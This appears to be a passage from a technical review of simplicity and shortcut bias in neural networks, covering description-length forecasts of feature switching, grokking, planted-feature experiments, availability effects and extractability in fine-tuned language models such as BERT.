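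It also matters whether gradient descent behaves like random drawing. Earlier experiments disagreed. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) traced the disagreement to the amount of data, since the experiment against had used at most 32 training examples and the one in favour had used many more. They studied image networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, so that "share" means a count of settings. Drawing settings until one fits would take far too long, so they used a random walk that avoids accuracy levels it has visited often, which lets it estimate how many settings lie at the rare ones.

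Gradient descent's advantage in test accuracy over random drawing generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 to 600 images. Shares are therefore probably least reliable as a forecast when data are scarce. The two methods could also reach the same accuracy by using different features, which the experiment did not test.

### Low frequencies and low-order statistics

Two other measures concern the order in which networks learn. *Spectral bias* is the tendency to learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones. One can write a function as a sum of waves, and the function is low-frequency if its output changes slowly as the input changes. A rule based on a photograph's average brightness is low-frequency because altering a few pixels hardly changes its output.

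*Distributional simplicity bias* concerns the statistics of the data. First-order statistics are averages, such as the mean value of each pixel in pictures of ships. Second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher orders involve three or more pixels. Refinetti and colleagues (2023) trained networks on increasingly faithful synthetic copies of a dataset. Early in training, these networks did about as well on the real data as networks trained on it.

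*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* reverses that design by training on real images and testing on altered ones. If a network uses only low-order statistics, it should pass two tests. First, if images from one class are altered to match the low-order statistics of another, the network should give them the second class's label. Second, removing all higher-order information while keeping the averages and pairwise relationships should not hurt the network's performance. Networks largely passed both tests early in training and failed them later. When the researchers adjusted each pixel's distribution to match another class, networks assigned the new class from roughly step 16 to step 4,096, and the effect peaked around step 512.

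In text, the counterpart of a low-order statistic is the frequency of a single word or short sequence. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) review evidence in *Position* that, during training, a language model's predictions correlate first with the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words), then with those of pairs, then triples.

These statistics are easy to calculate in advance, and they would have shown that brightness was a likely shortcut in the altered photographs of cats and dogs. But they predict only what a network learns early in training, because networks later learn more than low-order statistics.

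### A rule on which the measures disagree

One example is the rule that outputs 1 when seven random bits contain an odd number of ones. The rule is very simple by the length of the shortest program, because one line of code can compute it. By frequency it is as complex as possible, because flipping any bit flips the answer. It is also as complex as possible by low-order statistics, because any six of the bits give no information about the answer without the seventh. Its share of parameter settings depends on the network. For example, the neuron above could not compute XOR, the two-bit version of this rule, with any setting.

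Simplicity measures can also rate two rules as equal when training favors one of them. In the two-feature model of gradient descent, each rule depends only on the sign of one number, so the two are about equally short to write down, yet the larger feature supplied nearly all of the output.

Biderman and colleagues point out that even spectral bias and distributional simplicity bias are distinct, since spectral bias concerns the frequencies that make up the learned function and distributional simplicity bias concerns the distribution of the data. Anyone who predicts that a network will learn the simpler feature therefore has to specify how they measure simplicity, and evidence for one measure does not automatically support another.

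### Description length and the switch point

Description length has one advantage over these measures: it puts a feature's complexity and its predictivity in the same unit, bits. Imagine sending someone the labels of a dataset whose inputs they already have. One could send a model and then correct its mistakes. A simple model costs little to send but leaves more to correct. Marty and colleagues treat a trained network as if it minimised the total,

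J = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p, and the sum is its total cross-entropy loss on the training examples, measured in bits.

Some of the second cost is unavoidable because even the best possible model can't predict a random label. Subtracting that part leaves the excess cost per example, d. With N examples, the network should then adopt the solution with the lowest value of

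L + N × d.

The first term is fixed and the second grows with the data. If solution 1 is simpler but less accurate than solution 2, they swap places at

N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (d₁ − d₂).

Suppose a shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and has an excess code length of 0.30 bits per example, while the core feature takes 2,000 bits and has an excess code length of 0.05 bits per example. Then N* = 1,800 / 0.25 = 7,200. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 500 bits for the shortcut and 2,050 for the core feature, so the theory predicts that the network will learn the shortcut. With 20,000 examples, the totals are 6,200 and 3,000 bits, so it predicts the core feature.

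The forecast is fragile when the two features are almost equally predictive. If the shortcut's excess code length falls to 0.10 bits per example, N* rises to 36,000, and an error of 0.01 bits in the excess would move N* to 30,000 or 45,000. If the features are equally predictive, the denominator is zero and the model with the shorter description is preferred at every N, so the forecast depends entirely on the estimates of description length.

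### Measuring a model's length by how fast a network learns it

A model's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of its shortest possible description, which nobody can compute in general. The storage needed for all its parameters would be a misleading measure, because the same network needs the same storage whichever rule it has learned. Marty and colleagues use *prequential coding* instead.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains this method with a sender and a receiver. Both have identical copies of an untrained network, the same training procedure and the same inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender uses the network's prediction to encode the first label in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network assigns to that label. Both then train their copies on the label, which keeps the copies identical,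 and move on to the next one. At the end, the receiver has the trained network even though the sender never transmitted its parameters.

Early labels cost more than later ones because the network has not yet learned to predict them. Adding up the extra cost gives the description length of the final model:

L ≈ Σ [loss on example i before training on it − final loss].

Suppose the loss is 1 bit per label for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 200, and 0.1 bits from then on. The description length counts only the loss above the final 0.1 bits, so it is 100 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.4 = 170 bits. By this measure, a model is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

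Retraining after each new example would be far too slow, so Marty and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on datasets of exponentially increasing size. They used each network's loss to estimate the code length of the next block of labels.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues built a task from images of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5. Each image belonged to one of two environments. In the first, digits 5 and above were red and the rest were green. In the second, the colours were reversed. The right-hand column of pixels could also contain a watermark, which the researchers drew from a separate set of random patterns for each environment.

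The first scenario set colour against shape, with no watermark. Shape always gave the right label, while colour was right 75% of the time because three quarters of the images came from the first environment. Encoding the labels using colour takes about 0.81 more bits per example than using shape, but colour is very easy to learn. The theory predicts that a network will use colour when data are scarce and shape when data are plentiful.

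The second scenario shows how more data can make a network less robust. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so a network using shape alone could be right at most 85% of the time. They also made the two environments equally common, which left colour useless on its own. But the watermark identified the environment, and the environment and colour together determined the label exactly. To use this, a network had to learn 100 watermark patterns, 50 for each environment. The theory predicts that a network will use shape at moderate dataset sizes and switch to the watermark once there is enough data to justify the added complexity, after which it would fail on images with new watermarks.

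The researchers used pilot runs to estimate how hard each feature was to learn, shuffling everything else in the images so that only that feature could predict the label. They then trained networks on the full task at many dataset sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

Across all the settings they tried, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976 and lay close to the line where the two are equal. Making colour less predictive brought the switch to shape forward. Adding watermark patterns delayed the switch away from shape, as the theory requires. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction for this last effect.)

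This is strong evidence for a narrow claim. The watermark sets ranged from 1 to 100 patterns, which produced a wide range of switch points and made a high correlation easier to obtain. All the networks had only two hidden layers. The theory also predicts an abrupt switch, whereas real networks used both features over a range of dataset sizes.

The forecast also took more compute than training a single network on the full task and looking at what it learned, because it needed pilot runs for each feature at many dataset sizes. The pilot runs also require shuffling the features independently, which is easy with a coloured digit but much harder with the background of a photograph. Still, the forecast isn't circular, because the pilot runs never put two features in competition and so could have failed to predict which would win. Gradient starvation, for example, could have changed the result.

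### Memorising, generalising and weight decay

Parameter size, a different measure of simplicity, helps explain *grokking*, in which a network first fits its training examples perfectly but does badly on new ones, then does well on both after much more training. The usual task is modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the network learns two mechanisms, or *circuits*, one that memorises the examples and a generalising one that computes the sum. Training minimises cross-entropy plus *weight decay*, a penalty on the size of the parameters. Even when every training answer is correct, larger output scores still lower the cross-entropy by making the answers more confident, but they require larger parameters, which raise the penalty. A circuit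 is more *efficient* if it produces the same scores with smaller parameters, and further training shifts strength towards the more efficient circuit. Grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

As in the compression theory, the outcome depends on the amount of data. A circuit that computes the sum needs nothing extra to handle another example, while a memorising circuit has to store it. So there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient.

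From this, Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if training continues on a small enough subset of its examples. They called this *ungrokking* and knew of no earlier report of it. They also predicted that final test accuracy would drop suddenly near the critical size as the subset shrank, and that the strength of weight decay would not affect that accuracy, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. Experiments confirmed all three predictions.

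They also thought that a network trained near the critical size might learn a mixture of the two circuits, though their theory did not require it. At least 6 of 200 such runs ended with clearly intermediate accuracy.

Few theories of training have predicted new phenomena in this way, but the efficiency account depends on weight decay, and grokking can happen without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has some similar effect. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that, without weight decay, networks that had grokked stopped generalizing after about 10⁷ steps on their original data, which the efficiency account does not cover. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) finds that certain transformers (the usual design for language models) follow the same reasoning paths whether or not they have grokked, which calls into question the picture of competing circuits,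 at least for those models.

Efficiency concerns which circuit a network ends up with, not which it learns first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) studied this second question using small transformers learning modular division. Some models generalised immediately even though they had enough capacity to memorise every example. Song and Ye measured how long models of each size took to generalise on the real task and how long they took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Larger models did both faster, but their speed increased more for memorising. Grokking should therefore begin at roughly the model size where memorising becomes as fast as generalising.

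Across ten versions of the task, each based on a different prime number, this method ranked the model sizes at which grokking began almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.988), though its predicted sizes were typically about 48% too high. Extrapolating to larger primes was a better test of forecasting, because the generalisation times came from the task itself. Curves fitted to primes up to 139 implied that no model of any size would consistently grok above about 168. Song and Ye found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, and none at the three larger primes they tried.

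### Simple for which network?

If simplicity depends on the network, no single ranking of features can predict what every network will learn. In *What They Do When in Doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) trained several network designs on the same tiny, ambiguous datasets and found large differences in what they learned. In one task, the only training example paired an input of 40 a's with an output of 40 b's. A network could learn to output as many b's as there were a's, or always to output 40. All 100 runs of an LSTM, a network that reads its input one symbol at a time, learned to match the number of a's. More than 90% of the convolutional networks and transformers learned to output 40 b's whatever the input.

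In another task, networks were trained on nine-symbol strings to output the middle symbol, which was also the fifth. On strings of other lengths, every convolutional network output the fifth symbol, while 69% of transformers output the middle one and none output the fifth.

Small changes in the data also mattered. When the single example mapped 20 a's to 40 b's, 94% of the LSTMs learned to double the number, but when it mapped 10 a's to 20 b's, 95% learned to add 10. The two rules are equally simple to describe in words in both cases.

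Kharitonov and Chaabouni found that prequential description length tracked these differences closely. For the convolutional network, the description length was almost zero for the fifth-symbol rule and 203 nats for the middle-symbol rule (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For the transformer, it was 35 nats for the fifth-symbol rule and 5 for the middle-symbol rule. Some of this agreement is built into the method, however. They trained each network on the ambiguous examples first and then measured how compactly it could encode each rule's answers to new questions, so the result partly reflects which rule the network had already learned. Isolating the features, as Marty and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

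Earlier training also changes description lengths. Donoway and colleagues define description length so that it depends on the starting parameters and the training procedure as well as the data. A pretrained model that can already recognise bird species needs few examples to start using species as a label, so the rule has a short description for that model. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining could in this way make complex solutions available with less data. In the invented example, cutting the core feature's description length from 2,000 to 500 bits would lower N* from 7,200 to 1,200.

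The objection therefore rules out any universal ranking of features by simplicity, but it doesn't apply to a measurement made on the network in question. That measurement must use the same architecture and starting parameters as the run it is meant to predict, and it will usually require some training.

### Whether the bias is in the data

Biderman and colleagues raise another possibility, that networks may learn whatever patterns occur disproportionately often. Nature, or the way people collect data, might favour patterns with low frequencies and low-order statistics. Networks would then appear biased towards simplicity only because simple patterns were more common in their data. They do not test this hypothesis.

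The training data cannot be the whole explanation. Mingard and colleagues found a strong bias in networks that had not been trained on any data. Changing the spread of the starting weights also changed how well networks learned the same examples. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's networks were trained on identical data but learned different rules.

The hypothesis is harder to rule out for photographs and text. In the linear theory of clustered data, being more common was enough to make a shortcut faster to learn. A pair of words also occurs at least as often as any longer phrase that contains it, so a model that learned the most common patterns first would learn pairs before triples even if it had no preference for simplicity. Separating the effect of frequency from that of simplicity requires data in which the complex pattern is more common than the simple one.

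## Experiments that plant competing features in the training data

When experimenters plant the features themselves, they know which rules fit the training examples and how often each rule is right. They can also scramble each feature separately to see which one a trained network uses.

### Digits joined to photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and a small photograph in the other. Every picture in one class paired a 0 with a car, and every picture in the other class paired a 1 with a truck. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pictures, and all four reached 100% accuracy.

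To see which half the networks used, Shah and colleagues shuffled one half at a time among the test pictures, so that it no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the digits made the networks' outputs essentially random, while shuffling the photographs changed almost nothing, including the networks' confidence. The photographs could also have been used to predict the label, since GoogLeNet, one of the four designs, reached 95.4% accuracy at telling the cars from the trucks.

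That figure could also reflect a difference in accuracy. If a network can get 100% from the digits and only about 95% from the photographs, the digits are the better feature in practice as well as the easier one. Shah and colleagues therefore built artificial data in which they could define simplicity exactly. Each input is a list of numbers, and each number is a feature. For a "linear" feature, one threshold separates the two classes. For a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands, so a classifier needs several straight pieces to separate them (four for five bands, six for seven). A feature is simpler if it needs fewer pieces.

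Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on one linear feature and 49 five-band features used only the linear one. A wide fully connected network did the same when there were 249 five-band features. When there was no linear feature, the networks used a five-band feature over the seven-band ones. They could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy once the researchers removed the simplest one.

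In another version, the linear feature carried no information in a tenth of the examples, so a classifier using it alone could be right at most 95% of the time. Each of the 49 seven-band features predicted the label in every example, so frequency can't explain a preference for the linear one. Fully connected networks still relied only on the linear feature and scored about 95% on test data, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay. They classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly, which is more than the linear feature allows, so they must have fitted many of the remaining examples in a way that did not generalize to new data.

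Shah and colleagues proved a related result for a network with one hidden layer, whose inputs are one linear feature, one three-band feature and many pure noise inputs. After a few steps of training, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. The three-band weights have hardly moved from their starting values, because early training relies on linear relationships with the label. When one class is in the middle band and the other is split evenly between the outer two, both classes have the same average, so the three-band feature has no such relationship.

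Counting pieces would have correctly predicted which feature the network learned in every one of these artificial datasets. We can't do this for photographs, because nobody knows how many pieces it takes to separate cars from trucks. Shah and colleagues instead treated the digits as the simple feature because digits are plainly easier to classify.

### Getting a network to use the photographs

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, used the digits and photographs again to test whether training could recover the ignored half. Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network in repeated rounds. After each round, Yunis used a singular value decomposition of every weight matrix to find the three input directions to which that layer responded most strongly. Each later round started from new random weights and blocked all the directions found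 in earlier rounds.

Replacing the digit in each picture with one from the wrong class, while keeping the picture's label, produced nearly 100% error in the early rounds. Swapping the photographs made no difference in those rounds, which reproduces the original finding. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced more than 70% error, while the error from swapping the digits fell below 50%, so the later networks did use the photographs. They also made more errors on ordinary test pictures, because blocking directions had removed much of the information in the digits.

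Yunis also trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a feature from a network's internal activity. Probes on the middle layers distinguished cars from trucks with 65% accuracy for networks from early rounds and 69% for networks from late rounds. This is evidence only of what the networks represented, since the early networks held some information about the photographs but their answers did not depend on it. The improvement is also uncertain, because the reported spread for the late rounds was almost four percentage points.

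The reanalysis does not contradict Shah and colleagues' result about ordinary training. A network can learn the photograph signal and will use it if the training procedure removes the alternative. Networks trained with a milder change, the Muon optimiser, which strengthens weak directions in each update, still ignored the photographs. Blocking directions also did not help much in larger image networks, where groups of networks trained this way did about as well on new tasks as groups that differed only in their random starting weights.

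### Reading features from an untrained network

A probe applied before training can also help forecast which feature a network will learn. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. They found that linear probes could decode all three features from networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture, in both AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and the deeper ResNet-50.

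They then trained networks on images in which two features both predicted the label perfectly and the third was irrelevant. Colour was much easier to read from the trained network than shape when those two competed, and shape was much easier to read than texture when those two competed. Both results matched the order before training. The feature that was harder to read sometimes became harder to read than it had been in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

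This is promising but thin evidence for a forecasting method, because there were only two contests and random guessing would pick both winners one time in four. Hermann and Lampinen also judged the winner by what a probe could read, not by which feature determined the answers. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain why the strength of a representation can be misleading. They describe a network that reliably computed both an easy feature and a hard one, each with its own output. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for only about 5%.

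In a separate experiment with 32-bit strings, Hermann and Lampinen directly measured which feature a network used. Half of each string contained an easy, linear feature, and the other half contained a hard feature that required computing an XOR. The hard feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the easy feature's accuracy from 50% to 100%. To measure reliance on one feature, they tested the network on strings in which the other was uninformative. The network relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one even when the easy feature was right only 80% of the time.

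A forecaster who looked only at predictivity would have expected the network to use the hard feature. Probing the untrained network would have suggested the easy feature instead, because it was easier to read from that network. But when the easy feature's predictivity was low enough, the network used the hard feature, and probing an untrained network doesn't show how low that has to be.

### Several equally predictive cues

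Scimeca and colleagues trained networks on drawings of simple objects in which colour, size, shape and orientation each indicated the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on all combinations of these features and scored the same answers four times, each time treating a different feature as the correct label. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour is the label and 33.3% when any other feature is.

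A fully connected network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches, both came close to that result. A 20-layer ResNet also relied most on colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The order varied little over ten random starts. When colour no longer indicated the label, size ranked first and the rest of the order stayed the same. In photographs of faces, all three designs relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

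To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity. They trained ResNets of different widths to predict one cue at a time and recorded the smallest that could fit the training labels with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. None of the networks they tried, including one with 273,000 parameters, could fit orientation.

These measurements, which one could make before putting the cues in competition, rank all four cues in the order the ResNet preferred them. A random ranking would do that one time in 24. The measurements require separate labels for each cue and a series of training runs. The estimates for neighbouring cues also differed by a factor of nearly four or more, so the experiment gives little idea of how well the method would rank cues with closer estimates.

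Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks favour simple cues because these cues take up more of the parameter space, with many more settings of the weights classifying by colour than by orientation. They tested this by training a network to use one cue, disturbing its weights by a random amount and training it again on the ambiguous drawings. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large disturbances. Networks that had used another cue shifted towards colour as the disturbance grew. Orientation was the easiest to dislodge, then size, then shape. This matches the order of preference from least to most preferred, except that size and shape are swapped.

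They also traced a path through the parameter space from a colour-based network to an orientation-based one, keeping the training loss near zero throughout. Networks along the path classified by colour until close to the orientation-based end.

The results of both tests fit the explanation, but neither test measures volume directly. A single path covers very little of a space with thousands of dimensions, and retraining a disturbed network shows where gradient descent goes, which may depend on more than volume. Neither test would help a forecaster, because both start from networks that already use a known cue.

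### Setting predictivity and availability separately

In all of these experiments, the easy and hard features are different kinds of thing, such as a colour and an angle, so it is difficult to say how much easier one is than the other. Hermann and colleagues built a data generator that makes a feature easier or harder by a chosen amount without changing how well it predicts the label.

Each example has a label y, which is −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers: z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each number follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance 1, so a larger μ moves the two classes further apart. The feature's predictivity is then

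ρ = Φ(μ),

where Φ(μ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below μ. For example, μ = 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and μ = 1.04 gives 0.85. In the main experiments, the two hidden numbers also have a correlation of 0.6 within each class.

The network does not see z_s and z_c. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factor α is the feature's *amplification*. Raising it spreads the feature's values over a wider range, and has no effect on how well the feature predicts the label. The generator can also make a feature less available by *nesting*, which means passing it through one or more random layers of tanh units before adding it to the input. The information is still there, but the network has to undo the layers to get at it.

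### Measuring the bias against the best classifier

To measure what a network has learned, Hermann and colleagues give it n = 900 test inputs that cover an even grid of values of z_s and z_c. Writing the network's answer ŷ as 0 or 1, they calculate

reliance = (2/n) ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| ).

A classifier's reliance on the shortcut is +1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the core feature. Its *shortcut bias* is this reliance minus that of the best possible classifier.

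If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.90 and the shortcut 0.85, the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut, and its reliance is about −0.67. If the shortcut's predictivity falls to about 0.78, the best classifier gives it no weight, because with a correlation of 0.6 the shortcut adds nothing to what the core feature provides.

A positive shortcut bias means that the network uses the shortcut more than it should, but not necessarily more than it uses the core feature. In the example with predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85, a network that relied equally on both features would have a reliance of 0 and a shortcut bias of 0.67.

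### When availability outweighs predictivity

Hermann and colleagues first trained fully connected networks with eight layers of 128 ReLU units on 3,200 examples. They held the core feature's predictivity at 0.90 and varied the shortcut's predictivity and amplification, averaging over ten runs for each combination. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more amplified one. They even preferred a less predictive shortcut when its advantage in amplification was large enough. In one illustrated case, the shortcut bias was 0.53. The pattern also held when the researchers changed the correlation between the features to 0.4 or 0.8.

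Nesting had a similar effect. When two features were equally amplified, networks favoured one that was directly present in the input over one behind several random layers.

The network's design also affected the bias. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature and predictivity was 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. In another comparison, with equally predictive features and an amplification ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than linear networks that started from the same weights. One hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias, while linear networks had relatively little.

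Based on these results, amplifying the shortcut, making the core feature harder to extract, or adding layers should increase the bias. Predicting the size of the bias for a new network would still require a pilot run, because the same data produced different biases in networks of different depths.

### Why scale can matter in one linear model and not in another

The result for linear networks differs from the two-feature calculation, in which a purely linear model drew 16/17 of its output from the larger of two perfectly redundant features, because Hermann and colleagues' features are noisy. Each feature is wrong on some examples, and often not the same ones as the other, so some combinations of the two fit the data better than others.

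If z_s and z_c are not perfectly redundant, a linear model trained with squared error has exactly one best function of them. Multiplying the shortcut by 64 makes the best weight on it 64 times smaller and leaves the function unchanged. Scale therefore affects how quickly gradient descent reaches that function, but not whether it gets there if training continues for long enough. If the features are perfectly redundant, there is no single best function, and scale can determine which one training reaches.

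Unlike a linear network, a network with nonlinear units can bend its decision boundary to fit individual noisy examples, so many functions fit the training data about equally well even when the features are not redundant. Scale can again influence which of these functions the network learns, and this may be why the bias appears as soon as the hidden units are nonlinear.

### The kernel result

Hermann and colleagues also analysed the bias mathematically, using the neural tangent kernel of very wide networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the examples of each class lie in a tight cluster, and they used a quadratic approximation of the ReLU kernel.

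The analysis defines bias through *sensitivity*, which is how much the shape of the predicted function changes when one feature's scale changes slightly. A network has an availability bias if it is more sensitive to the feature with the larger scale. For linear networks, they prove that the two sensitivities are always equal. For ReLU networks, the sensitivities differ, and the sign of the difference is the sign of

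a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²,

where a₁ and a₂ are the features' scales. The network is thus more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ. If the features are equally predictive, the one with the larger scale always wins. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the less predictive feature wins once its scale is more than 1.28/1.04 ≈ 1.24 times that of the other.

This is a rare explicit result on how predictivity trades off against availability, but it gives only the direction of the bias. The two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative, and the theorem does not convert that difference into a shortcut bias that could be compared with an experiment. The proof also covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it can't explain why deeper networks had a larger bias. The paper's claim that shortcut bias is an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures is broader than this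 proof supports.

The linear theorem also uses "unbiased" in a narrow sense. A linear kernel has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue here, so in this analysis changing a feature's scale changes the size of the predictions but not their shape. Both sensitivities are therefore zero. The eigenfunction itself is proportional to

a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂.

When the two features are equally predictive and have scales of 4 and 1, the theorem gives the larger feature 16 times as much weight, the same ratio as in the two-feature calculation. The ratios should match because the tight clusters make the features almost perfectly redundant. The theorem and the calculation give the same function and differ only in how they define bias.

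### From amplification to pixels

Amplification has no exact counterpart in a photograph, so Hermann and colleagues tried using an object's *footprint*, the number of pixels it covers, instead. They chose it because of an earlier finding that networks tend to classify by the larger of two objects. They drew images with a circle and a square at random positions. The circle's colour depended on z_s and the square's on z_c, so they could reuse the hidden numbers and the measure of bias from before.

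A ResNet-18 trained on these images became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew from one to five times its original area. At four times the area, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. Area is the easiest predictor to measure in any of these experiments, because it only requires counting pixels before training.

The researchers then varied how often the background matched the bird in the Waterbirds photographs. The bird indicated the right label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch did better on pictures where bird and background agreed and much worse where they conflicted. The best possible classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. The researchers found a similar pattern in celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict whether annotators had labelled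 a face "attractive" and the competing feature was a smile.

From this they concluded that the background was more available than the bird. That inference is circular on its own, but they also altered the images. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour made networks more accurate on pictures where bird and background conflicted. Blurring the background or adding noise to it also made networks rely more on the bird.

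Footprint would have correctly predicted which feature networks relied on in the shrunken-bird experiment, where the kernel-based measure of availability predicted the wrong one. But it can't be a general rule, because networks relied much more on colour than on shape in the drawings of simple objects, where both features covered the same pixels.

### Few, separable and known features

Planted features are easy to tell apart because the experimenter put each one in its own half of a picture, its own object or its own set of bits. In a real background such as water, the colour, texture and horizon line usually occur together, so scrambling one is likely to disturb the others. Several of the experiments also pair a very easy feature with a very hard one. A method that can rank a digit against a truck may fail on two features of similar difficulty, where a forecast would be most useful. The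 experiments also rank only features that somebody has already listed.

Rankings may also fail to carry over from one dataset to another. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks favored shape over texture, but the small convolutional network in the four-shape experiment mostly classified by texture, and networks trained on ImageNet also tend to do so. "Shape" and "texture" are broad labels, and how easily a network can use each depends on how the images depict it. In Hermann and Lampinen's images, a shape could fill a square 128 pixels wide, while a patch of 10 by 10 pixels was enough to identify a texture. A forecaster should therefore measure availability on the training data rather than rely on a general ranking of shape and texture.

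There is better evidence that rankings carry over between architectures. Scimeca and colleagues found that three very different architectures favoured the same cue, and Hermann and Lampinen found that two architectures ranked cues in the same order. The strength of the preference varies more. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports a stronger simplicity bias in a vision transformer than in ResNets, which fits the 20-layer ResNet's more mixed use of cues.

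The optimiser and the amount of training data can also change which feature a network relies on. Shah and colleagues found the same preference for simple features with several optimisers, but in the experiment with a label-revealing pixel, switching from SGD to Muon changed which feature a network relied on. Hermann and Lampinen trained their bit-string networks on only 256 examples, and the compression benchmark showed that the feature a network relies on can change as the dataset grows.

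## How pretraining and random seeds change the winner

Most of the networks in the planted-feature experiments started with random parameters. A pretrained language model starts with features it has already learned, some of which it can use after very little further training. A forecast for fine-tuning must therefore account for the model's state after pretraining as well as the fine-tuning data.

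Knowing which features a pretrained model represents is not enough to predict which one it will use after fine-tuning. In about 90% of the MNLI sentence pairs where the second sentence only reuses words from the first, the first sentence implies the second. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI learned to treat this overlap as a sign of entailment, so it would conclude from "the lawyer followed the judge" that the judge followed the lawyer. It relied on overlap even though BERT already represented a more reliable feature, who did what to whom, which researchers could read from its internal activity with over 90% accuracy.

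### Extractability and evidence

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that two quantities predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use: how easily the pretrained model can extract each feature, and how much evidence against the shortcut the fine-tuning data contain.

They measure extractability by prequential description length, which is short when a model can learn the feature from few examples. Voita and Titov (2020) introduced this measure for probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* because accuracy can be misleading. In one of their tests, a probe on the lowest layer of a language model scored 93.7% at naming parts of speech and 96.3% at reproducing tags randomly assigned to words. The description lengths were 173 kilobits for the parts of speech and 302 kilobits for the random tags,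 so the parts of speech were easier to learn.

Voita and Titov froze the pretrained model and trained only the probe. Lovering and colleagues let all the parameters change, which makes their measurement more like a small fine-tuning run. They then compare the two features by the ratio

relative extractability = MDL(shortcut) / MDL(core feature),

where MDL is the description length. A ratio above 1 means that the core feature is easier to extract.

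They measure the evidence against the shortcut as the share of training examples that contain the shortcut but not the core feature. A model that follows the shortcut gets these examples wrong. If the share is zero, every example with the shortcut also has the core feature, so the data contain no evidence against the shortcut.

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was the presence of a 2. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network stopped making errors once 0.1% of its training data were counterexamples. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept relying on the shortcut even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

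They next fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was sentence length. For each pair, they raised the share of counterexamples in steps from 0% to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which the model performed almost perfectly. The theory predicts a negative correlation between the ratio and this share. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. For the pairs with the highest ratios, the models used the core feature even without counterexamples.

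These results support a ranking of feature pairs, but they are weaker evidence for a forecasting method. For RoBERTa, the shortcut's description length alone predicted the outcome almost as well as the ratio did (−0.73). The two correlated measures also overlap. To measure the core feature's description length, Lovering and colleagues trained the model to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut, and the fine-tuned model had to learn the same distinction from the counterexamples. A forecaster would also need to write such counterexamples if the training data contained none. Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability is the cause.

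The idea may also apply outside supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on the same measure and reports a similar bias when models are trained with rewards.

### How much pretraining it takes to prefer grammar

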